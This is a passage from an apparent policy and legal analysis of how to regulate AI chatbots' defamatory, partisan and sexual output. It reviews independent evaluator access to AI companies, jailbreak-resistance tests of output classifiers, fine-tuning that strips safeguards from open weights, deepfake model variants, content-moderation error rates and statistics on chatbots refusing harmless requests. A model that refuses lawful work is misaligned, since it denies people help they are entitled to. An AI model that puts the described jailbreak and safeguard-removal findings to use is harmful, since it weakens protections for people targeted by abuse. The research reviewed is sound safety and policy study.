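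METR's earlier reviews are evidence that inside access can reveal things the public would miss. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version of its report that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had read both versions, and used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But readers have to take some of this on trust. In 2025 Anthropic completed a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, and METR (2025) could not publish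 the answers.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. The objection about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

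None of OpenAI's announced assessments concerns defamation, political slant or sexual images. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest one, a planned review of how well the company's own tests capture deception and manipulation. But the method could be adapted to those subjects. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For a neutrality duty, a company might claim that no system prompt, filter or reward treats the parties differently. An evaluator inside the company could compare the running prompt with the published one, inspect the reward data and sample real conversations, all of which are difficult or impossible from outside.

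Adapting the method would also create new problems. Evaluators who read conversations about politics would see what many people privately think, so the law would have to limit what they could record and pass on. People would also dispute the evaluators' neutrality, particularly if the company or the governing party had chosen them. A legislature could at least give evaluators the authority they lack. Both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act already let the Commission appoint outside experts to help it examine a company, and those experts would not depend on the company's goodwill.

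The newspaper is far too small to house a team of evaluators, and thousands of businesses run similar chatbots. The councillor doesn't need such a team, because the most useful evidence would be a record of the one conversation, with the model version, the full prompt, any archive articles the chatbot retrieved and the filter's score. A legislature could require operators to keep such records for a few months and hand over the relevant one when a court orders it. Storage would cost very little, but the newspaper would have to keep every reader's questions on its servers for that time.

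## Which layers hold against jailbreaks and released weights

An operator can record a conversation only if it takes place on servers the operator controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home leaves no such record and avoids most of the operator's other safeguards. How well a layer holds therefore depends on whether the attacker uses a hosted service or has the weights.

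A user of a hosted service can send it text or images but cannot change the system behind it. To get a forbidden reply, the user needs a jailbreak that gets past the model's trained refusals, the system prompt and the output classifier. The operator can also watch for repeated attempts, close the account and fix weaknesses it learns of.

A person who has the weights can run the model without the developer's system prompt, classifier or monitoring, so the only safeguards left are those that the training data and fine-tuning put into the parameters. The developer also cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

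### What output classifiers withstand

The most detailed published results for hosted services come from Anthropic. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that the company trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. If the list changes, the company can retrain the filters on new examples. One filter screened users' requests and another screened the replies. The system required 23 per cent more computation and refused 0.38 per cent of real queries.

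Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested successors that use less computing power in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They invited people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden requests in a given field. The eight target questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

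| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
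| The final system, which starts with a check of the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the amount of computation needed. If the system in the first row added 23 per cent, as the original did, the final one would add less than 1 per cent. The gain in robustness is less certain, because even if the final system were no better than the one before it, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time by chance.

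Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

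At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one query in 2,000, a service that handles 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them, and some would be legitimate. The classifier that checks internal activity flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did, so scientists may be wrongly refused more often than other users.

### How much effort an attack takes

Since no system has proved unbreakable, the useful measure is how much work an attacker has to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined. Of two systems released six months apart, the first took an expert 10 minutes to break, using a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than most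 subjects.

The institute found that a model's resistance to attack depended on how much its developer had invested in defences and had almost no relation to how capable the model was. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, supports this by comparing four leading models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. The defences of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

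Such comparisons could help courts and regulators decide whether a company's safeguards are reasonable. A company would struggle to call a defence impractical if its competitors already use it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* came with a proposed minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. A standard like this could supply evidence of what reasonable care requires, which Mark Walters lacked in his libel claim against OpenAI.

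### From weapons to speech

None of these tests involved defamation, political slant or sexual images, and there are good reasons to expect safeguards to do worse on those subjects. The UK institute often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse. Companies also build some classifiers for a single subject, so other subjects depend on the model's trained refusals.

The attacker's task in these tests is also harder than producing most unlawful speech. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which has to produce accurate information over many exchanges, from a single toxic reply. A defence that makes an attack unreliable can hinder someone who needs a long series of correct answers, but it gives much less protection to a person who would be harmed by one fake nude image.

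Another difficulty is that the legality of speech depends on facts unavailable to a classifier. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a statement that the councillor took bribes is lawful if it is true. Suppose the newspaper's chatbot gives 20,000 answers a day, 4,000 of them name someone, and 10 of those are defamatory. A classifier that caught nine of the 10 and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would block about 200 lawful answers a day. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent, it would block about two. But that accuracy would require information about which accusations were true, and training on artificial examples cannot supply the facts of what happened in a local court last week.

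Resistance to jailbreaks matters less for some duties than for others. The councillor's problem began with an ordinary question. If a user instead tricks the chatbot into making an accusation, the user already knows how it came about, and most of the harm begins when the user publishes it, for which the law can hold them responsible. A neutral chatbot does not stop being neutral because someone worked hard to get a partisan speech out of it. A user can remove a visible label without a jailbreak by cropping the picture.

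Sexual images are different because many users try to defeat the safeguards, as they did with Grok. But a classifier can recognise nudity without knowing who is in the picture, so a company willing to refuse all realistic nudes could build a fairly strong filter. That filter would also block lawful images that the European ban does not cover.

### How long trained refusals last

The trained refusals released with a model's weights are easy to remove. According to the UK institute, basic techniques can remove them with few resources. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards resist further training and found that other researchers had consistently undone these safeguards within several hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning leaves the underlying ability in place.

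Safeguards can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material and was among the most durable methods known. They then trained the protected models further on harmless Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly stopped working. A newspaper that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its court reports could lose a safeguard in the same way without noticing.

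A user can try to jailbreak a model without changing its weights, and a downloaded model has no outside classifier to catch the attempt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against a common jailbreak. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models used for comparison.

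### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Filtering the training data might last longer, because further training cannot restore an ability that the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to exclude relatively harmless knowledge that served as a stand-in for information about biological weapons.

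The researchers used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. Their filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of all documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, the milder version used a classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and kept them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

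The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the excluded one, where they scored no better than chance on one type of test. The researchers then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the excluded kind of text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of the best fine-tuned safeguards.

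O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and could not hold a conversation. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood every attack. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, which a determined attacker could easily afford. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, since a comparable research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

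That obstacle hardly exists for unlawful speech, because abusive posts, pornography and photographs of most people are free online. The weakness with supplied information applies here too. A model trained without the bribery story could still repeat it from a misleading article in the newspaper's own archive.

### Two later tests of filtering

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the result in October in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. A model can have different mathematical forms that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. The researchers retrained the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on the excluded subject. After 293 training updates, the filtered model in its original form answered 58.5 per cent of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model.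 In another form, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no real resistance, but their figures do not quite establish this. On questions left out of the retraining, the reformulated model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent, so some advantage may have remained. They ran each test only three times and stopped long before 10,000 steps. They did prove, however, that removing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly. A regulator therefore could not certify a model as tamper-resistant merely by checking that its training data was clean.

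A month later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported a stronger version of filtering, using medical knowledge as the subject to exclude. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it at regular intervals during training to push the model away from medicine. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about three times to 20 times. The main side effect was some loss of knowledge about biology, the field closest to medicine.

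Even so, 2.09 million tokens is less text than 20 novels, and about 0.01 per cent of what the model originally trained on. It is also far less than the 300 million tokens that filtering alone withstood in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured different things. A model can probably relearn to predict general medical text much more easily than it can relearn to answer specialised questions about pathogens. A law that required models to withstand a fixed amount of retraining would have to specify the test carefully.

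### Facts and habits

These experiments concern factual knowledge, but most speech duties do not. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. This fits the earlier finding that some exposure to 4chan made a model easier to correct.

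The researchers suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of the documents. It does not work well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, because a model can pick these up from almost anything. This hypothesis fits the evidence so far.

If filtering training data removes knowledge more durably than tendencies, it would offer little lasting help with a neutrality duty, since political slant is a tendency. Defamation involves both, since recalling a particular false story depends on knowledge, but inventing accusations is a tendency. The ability to draw a naked body is more like knowledge, so filtering could help there. But training on any large collection of pornography would be enough to restore that ability, and many people want to restore it for lawful reasons.

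### Chinese models, hosted and downloaded

Chinese models provide a natural experiment in how well speech rules hold after a model's weights are released, because their developers must follow political restrictions at home and often publish the weights abroad. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-studied example.

Some of DeepSeek's restrictions belong to its hosted service. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked the service, in Chinese, to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. It sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The message appears to come from a separate filter, which someone running a downloaded copy of the model would not encounter.

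Other restrictions are in the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that three American models treated as unsafe. R1 answered about 97 per cent of these prompts with standard praise of China or its government's position, and refused the rest. The censorship persisted when people ran R1 on their own computers, whereas earlier researchers had mostly seen such censorship in online chatbots. Because the team chose the prompts because R1 censored them, the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter this censorship.

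TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one set of CAISI's test questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading official Chinese claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. The figure for American models was 2 to 3 per cent. The gap between languages can be much wider. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Anyone auditing a model for political neutrality should therefore test it in every language its users speak.

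The restrictions in the weights are not hard to remove. Naseh and colleagues got past R1's censorship on about 98 per cent of prompts. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on censored topics. Censorship can also fade through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's models answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, while a model distilled from it answered that there was.

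These studies used different models, languages and dates, so they cannot show how much of the censorship comes from each layer. But they suggest that trained behaviour stays in a model after its weights are released, while the filter does not. That behaviour reaches everyone who uses the model unmodified, including people in countries where the speech rule has no legal force, and lasts until someone removes it. If the newspaper built its chatbot on R1 and never tested it on Chinese politics, its readers would get answers on that subject that follow the Chinese government's position.

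### Image models made to depict real people

Image generators are a harsher test, because many people wanted the safeguards gone. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April, only as a hosted service. The company removed explicit images from the training data, screened prompts and pictures, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got it to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

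Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images. Users could easily switch the filter off, and the licence was effectively unenforceable. The training data included pornography. Within months, online communities formed to make sexual images with the model and share altered versions of it.

The two releases differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of any one safeguard. OpenAI's ability to suspend users may have mattered as much as its cleaner data. But anyone with the file could discard every safeguard that Stability AI relied on.

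People have since made many versions of open image models, each adapted to depict a particular real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable variants of this kind, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Each variant can produce any number of images. Women were the subjects of 96 per cent of the variants. Many of the descriptions indicated that the models were meant for making intimate images without consent, although the hosting sites' terms prohibited this.

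The same may be happening with video generators. In October 2025 Kamachee and colleagues looked for variants of ten popular open-weight video models on Civitai and on a site that archives its content. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62 per cent of the search results for explicit variants. It also accounted for 41 per cent of the results for other variants, so its general popularity partly explains its share of the explicit ones. The researchers counted all explicit material because they could not tell which of it was non-consensual.

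### Duties before release

A developer can't control copies of a model after releasing its weights, so any duty on the developer has to apply before release. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a company foreseeably contributes to harm if it trains a realistic video generator on explicit material, adds inadequate safeguards and then publishes the weights. A law based on this argument could require developers to filter explicit material out of the training data and to test how easily others can restore the model's ability to generate it. *TamperBench* (2026), an early test of this kind, compares 21 open-weight language models on how well they keep refusing harmful requests after tampering and whether they remain useful.

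The European image ban may not bind a developer who publishes only weights. A legislature could cover such developers by naming models explicitly. But it should not require safeguards that nobody can remove, since none exist and the rule would amount to a ban on open release. Open release is valuable because it allows independent research, reduces dependence on a few large companies, and lets a newspaper, for example, run a model on its own computers and keep its readers' questions private. A duty of reasonable care would preserve most of these benefits.

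Regulators have little recourse if a developer breaks the duty. Just Security points out that once people have downloaded weights such as those of Moonshot's Kimi K3, nobody can take them back. The European Commission can order a recall, which could stop official distribution of an open-weight model and stop businesses from offering it, but could not retrieve private copies.

For some risks, safeguards on closed models at least give governments and companies time to prepare for abilities that will soon be widely available. The UK institute cited estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in 2025. In July 2026, its joint evaluation with CAISI found that Kimi K3 still trailed leading American closed models in cyber capability. This gap helps little against unlawful speech, because an image generator from 2022 can already fake a nude photograph and a small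 language model can write a libel.

Labels are also hard to preserve after release. Stable Diffusion's original software added an invisible watermark, but users could turn it off. Developers can instead train a model to mark every picture it makes, so that copies of the model do too. Further training can weaken the mark, though. A duty to mark pictures can therefore work well for companies that run generators, but only partly for people who run their own.

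### Duties on sites that host models

Most people who want a specialised image model download one from a handful of sites rather than make their own, so those sites are a practical place for regulation. Kamachee and colleagues describe developers and hosting sites as the bottlenecks in a supply chain that reaches very large numbers of users.

The Digital Services Act's notice and action procedure suits these sites much better than chatbots. A model variant is a user-uploaded file that stays at one address, so the person it depicts can report it and the site can remove it for everyone. But that person has to know the file exists, and many will not.

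Kamachee and colleagues want sites to look for such models without waiting for complaints. This would often be easy, since *Deepfakes on Demand* found its 35,000 variants by analysing names, tags and descriptions. The EU's Digital Services Act limits how far governments can require it, because the Act forbids any general obligation to monitor what users store. A narrower rule might still be possible, such as a duty to check new uploads that carry a real person's name and a tag for explicit content. Uploaders would soon learn to leave out the name, but that would make the model harder for others to find.

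Civitai's experience suggests that a ban on one site makes models harder to find but does not eliminate them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. The news site 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. That number is substantial but far below 35,000. A ban like this also removes lawful models, such as one that an actor has made of their own face.

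### Duties on businesses and users

Many people use open-weight models through a website or app that someone else has built. The operator can add a system prompt and a classifier, watch for abuse and close accounts, so the law can require the same safeguards from the operator as from a company that runs its own closed model. This would apply to the newspaper if it ran an open model for its readers. It also applies to the operators of nudification apps, although many of them are hard to find.

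This leaves people who run a model privately and remove its safeguards. The European ban does not cover them, so the law has to rely on rules about harassment, privacy and intimate images. Investigators usually have a chance of identifying someone who posts an image or sends it to the victim, but almost no chance if the images never leave that person's computer, unless they search it for another reason.

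## How much lawful speech is lost: the record of content moderation

Most speech duties fall on companies because people who run models privately are hard to find. A company that loses money over unlawful replies, but not over lawful ones it blocks, has reason to block too much. Legal scholars noticed the same incentive in social media laws, and there is now some evidence of its effects there.

### Collateral censorship

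*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) defines collateral censorship as a state targeting one party to control another's speech. For example, the state threatens to punish a platform unless it finds and blocks certain users' posts. A platform has so many users that it loses little by silencing a few, while repeated liability for strangers' posts could seriously damage its business. It will therefore remove doubtful posts, and some that it merely fears someone might object to. Balkin compares this to the old licensing of printing presses, because an employee or an algorithm decides who may speak without a court considering whether the speech was lawful.

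Balkin makes an exception for publishers. A newspaper is liable for what its reporters write, but this liability raises no special problem because the newspaper has an interest in defending stories it paid them to investigate. That reason hardly applies to an AI company, even though its own model writes the replies, because the company has almost no stake in any one of the millions of replies its chatbot gives each day.

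### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became the best-known test of this theory. From January 2018 it required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually to deal with other unlawful posts within seven days. Companies could be fined up to €50 million for systematically failing to comply, but faced no penalty for removing lawful posts. In the law's first week Twitter suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for parodying a politician's anti-Muslim post, and critics took this as proof that they were right.

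Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, reported the companies' own figures for the first half of 2018. Of the posts that people complained about under the law, Twitter removed about 11 per cent, Facebook 21 per cent and YouTube 27 per cent. The companies were not deleting everything on request, but the figures don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. Facebook also checked complaints against its own rules first, so its figures leave out many removals that the law may have encouraged.

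Researchers drew opposite conclusions from this. Martin Eifert, who evaluated NetzDG for the German justice ministry in 2020, found no clear evidence of systematic over-removal. In 2021 a team led by Marc Liesching argued that companies were avoiding the law's finer distinctions by deleting posts under their own broader rules. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, had legal experts examine comments that had disappeared from German Facebook pages and YouTube channels. The experts judged about 99 per cent of the comments lawful. But the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted each one, so the result is weak evidence of the law's effect. NetzDG may well have caused some over-removal, but nobody has measured how much.

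### Billions of decisions, mostly under house rules

The Digital Services Act, which largely replaced NetzDG in 2024, produces far more data. Online platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43 per cent of the decisions fully automated. Many of the statements concern unsafe products or missing consumer information, so the total is a poor measure of restrictions on speech.

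Platforms rarely cited the law as their reason for these decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms took 99 per cent of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. This makes collateral censorship hard to detect, because a company worried about liability can write a broad rule and cite that instead of the law.

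The data also has serious faults, so the 43 per cent figure is only a rough guide. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social networks submitted for the second half of 2025. Half of X's statements arrived more than a month after the decision, and some companies' entries in the database conflicted with their own transparency reports. Earlier studies had found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation everywhere except in the database.

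In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.58 billion statements and found no significant change in platforms' moderation for the 2024 European elections. They could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database had failed to capture their changes.

### What happens when people appeal

Appeals give a better view of mistakes because someone reviews the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busiest independent dispute bodies, publishes its figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at another such body, User Rights, provide figures from there in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

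| Reviewer | Period | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on users' complaints | First two years of the Act | 30% of 165 million |
| Dispute bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on posts removed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 52% of nearly 600 |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on posts left up | April 2025 to March 2026 | 63% of more than 2,100 |
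| User Rights, where it reviewed the substance | 2025 | 72% |

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they think they have a good case, and most never appeal. Appeals Centre Europe also judges posts by the platform's own policies, so a removal it upholds may still have taken down lawful speech.

The table leaves out 7,378 cases that the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe decided without seeing the post. It can rule for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the post. Counting those rulings would raise its overall reversal rate from 59 to 88 per cent, but the increase would reflect the platforms' lack of cooperation rather than how well they judged the posts.

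The figures for posts left up complicate the theory of collateral censorship. Of the hate speech decisions it reviewed, Appeals Centre Europe reversed 45 per cent of removals but 70 per cent of decisions to leave reported posts online. Platforms evidently make many mistakes in both directions. Liability encourages them to remove more, but careful review costs money whether a post is removed or left up.

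Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the decisions of dispute bodies are not binding. User Rights, one of these bodies, reports that the outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90 per cent of its TikTok cases but only about 13 per cent of its Meta cases. In one successful case, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture followed Meta's rules on blurring. Facebook restored it the following March.

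### Meta's count of its own mistakes

Few companies have published estimates of how often they remove posts wrongly. Meta published one in January 2025, when it announced looser rules, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats it. Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks.

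Meta now publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was wrong, and these wrongful removals made up less than one in every thousand items posted. Because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, there could still have been more than a hundred million wrongful removals.

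A company can improve its precision simply by removing only the obvious cases. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta claimed to have halved its mistakes in the United States within a few months but did not explain how it calculated this. The digital rights group SMEX objects that the figures from before and after the new rules are hard to compare because the rules changed what counted as a violation. A court that judged a chatbot's filter by precision alone would reward a filter that missed most unlawful replies.

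Automation also lets one fault affect many people at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

### Whose speech the filters remove

Moderation mistakes affect some groups more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as other tweets. The bias came partly from the human labels used to train the classifiers. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. The blocklist behind the C4 web corpus had a similar bias.

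The rate of wrongful removal also differs by language. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Gaza. BSR found in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it sometimes sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

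An average error rate can therefore hide a serious problem for speakers of a minority dialect. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of lawful replies overall could meet a legal limit of 1 per cent while wrongly blocking 2 per cent of lawful replies in that dialect. To prevent this, the limit would need to apply separately to each main language and dialect.

### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly lawful replies

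Most of the replies a filter blocks can be lawful even if it classifies almost every reply correctly. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies, of which 1,000 are unlawful, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the unlawful replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones. The filter would block 950 unlawful replies and 9,990 lawful ones.

| | Unlawful replies | Lawful replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
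| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Delivered | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter classifies 99 per cent of all replies correctly, yet 91 per cent of those it blocks are lawful. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Lawful replies outnumber unlawful ones by 999 to one, so the filter blocks more lawful replies than unlawful ones, even though it blocks only a small share of the lawful replies and most of the unlawful ones.

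The filter could wrongly flag only about one lawful reply in 1,050 without blocking more lawful replies than unlawful ones. To match the precision that Meta reports for Facebook, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,600. Catching more unlawful replies would barely help. Even a filter that caught all 1,000 would still block 9,990 lawful ones.

A second check can help much more. If the company sent all 10,940 flagged replies to another reviewer that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the two together would block about 903 unlawful replies and 100 lawful ones. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes.

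### What the Court of Justice expects of a filter

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright directive and explained its conditions for compulsory filters. The directive made large content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless the platforms made their best efforts to prevent them. Poland argued that this forced platforms to scan every upload before publication.

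The EU's institutions replied that the legislature was not responsible for any restriction on speech. The Court disagreed, finding that the restriction was a direct consequence of the law because nobody at the hearing could name a practical alternative to automatic filters. A court could reach the same conclusion about a law that regulates only a chatbot's output, even though the law leaves the method to the company.

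The Court upheld the directive because of its safeguards, which it considered all the more necessary when an automated process imposes the restriction. The case was about users' uploads, but the right the Court applied also covers receiving information. A law that effectively required chatbot filters would probably need similar safeguards.

| Safeguard in the copyright directive | A possible equivalent for the newspaper's chatbot |
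|---|---|
| Platforms need only make best efforts against infringement, but must not block lawful uploads | Reasonable efforts to stop the false claim, with a stricter duty to let lawful replies through |
| Rightholders must first supply the relevant information | The councillor identifies the claim and explains why it is false |
| Platforms need not block material if they would have to assess its legality independently | The filter blocks repetitions of that claim, and the newspaper need not judge every accusation |
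| Users may quote, criticise and parody | The chatbot may report that the accusation was false, or discuss it as satire |
| Users can complain quickly to a human reviewer, and go to court | A reader learns that the filter blocked a reply and can ask a person to check it |

The Court set no numerical limit for how well a filter must tell lawful content from unlawful, but a filter would be hard to defend if 91 per cent of the replies it blocked were lawful, or if it refused every realistic nude. A filter that blocked one identified falsehood would be much easier to defend.

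### Chatbots that refuse lawful requests

Chatbots also refuse requests because of their training, before any filter checks a reply. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that heavy content restrictions or unclear liability could make models avoid sensitive subjects and become less useful for teaching and research. They cite XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution designed by Paul Röttger and colleagues. It contains 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, refused 38 per cent of them outright with its original system prompt, which consisted of a few sentences of cautious instructions, and 14 per cent without it.

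*OR-Bench*, a larger test by Justin Cui and colleagues, found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. Some models refused fewer harmless requests than others at the same level of safety, so a company can reduce the trade-off, but few models had avoided it.

Chatbots refuse some requests regardless of whether the answer would be lawful, and their refusals can also favour one side of a political argument. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech gave leading chatbots 140 requests on controversial but generally lawful subjects, and they refused about 40 per cent. All the chatbots refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports tournaments, while most agreed to write one in favour. In the same year AI Forensics, a European research group, found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked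 about nine in ten election questions in English but fewer than a third in German.

More recently, in May 2025, Anthropic reported a far lower refusal rate for Claude Opus 4, 0.07 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. That rate is not directly comparable with XSTest, which deliberately uses questions that models are likely to get wrong. But companies have a commercial reason to reduce refusals, because customers notice them. Heavier liability would weaken that reason without removing it.

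### Is a refused reply a smaller loss than a deleted post?

One view is that society can tolerate more mistaken refusals by chatbots than mistaken deletions of posts. Deleting a post silences a person who has already spoken, and may also erase the replies and take away its audience. When a chatbot refuses to write a leaflet, the user still has the right to publish one, and can write it without help, reword the request or try another chatbot.

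The argument works well for opinions the user already holds, but it is much weaker when the user wants information. A reader who asks whether the councillor has a criminal conviction cannot supply the answer and may not know where else to look. People who struggle to write, or who are using a second language, also lose more than fluent writers do. Switching chatbots helps only if the others behave differently, and a law that applies to all of them would tend to make them refuse the same things. The total loss may also be larger than it looks, because one trained refusal can affect everyone who asks the same question, whereas a mistaken deletion usually affects one post.

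### What a person can contest at each layer

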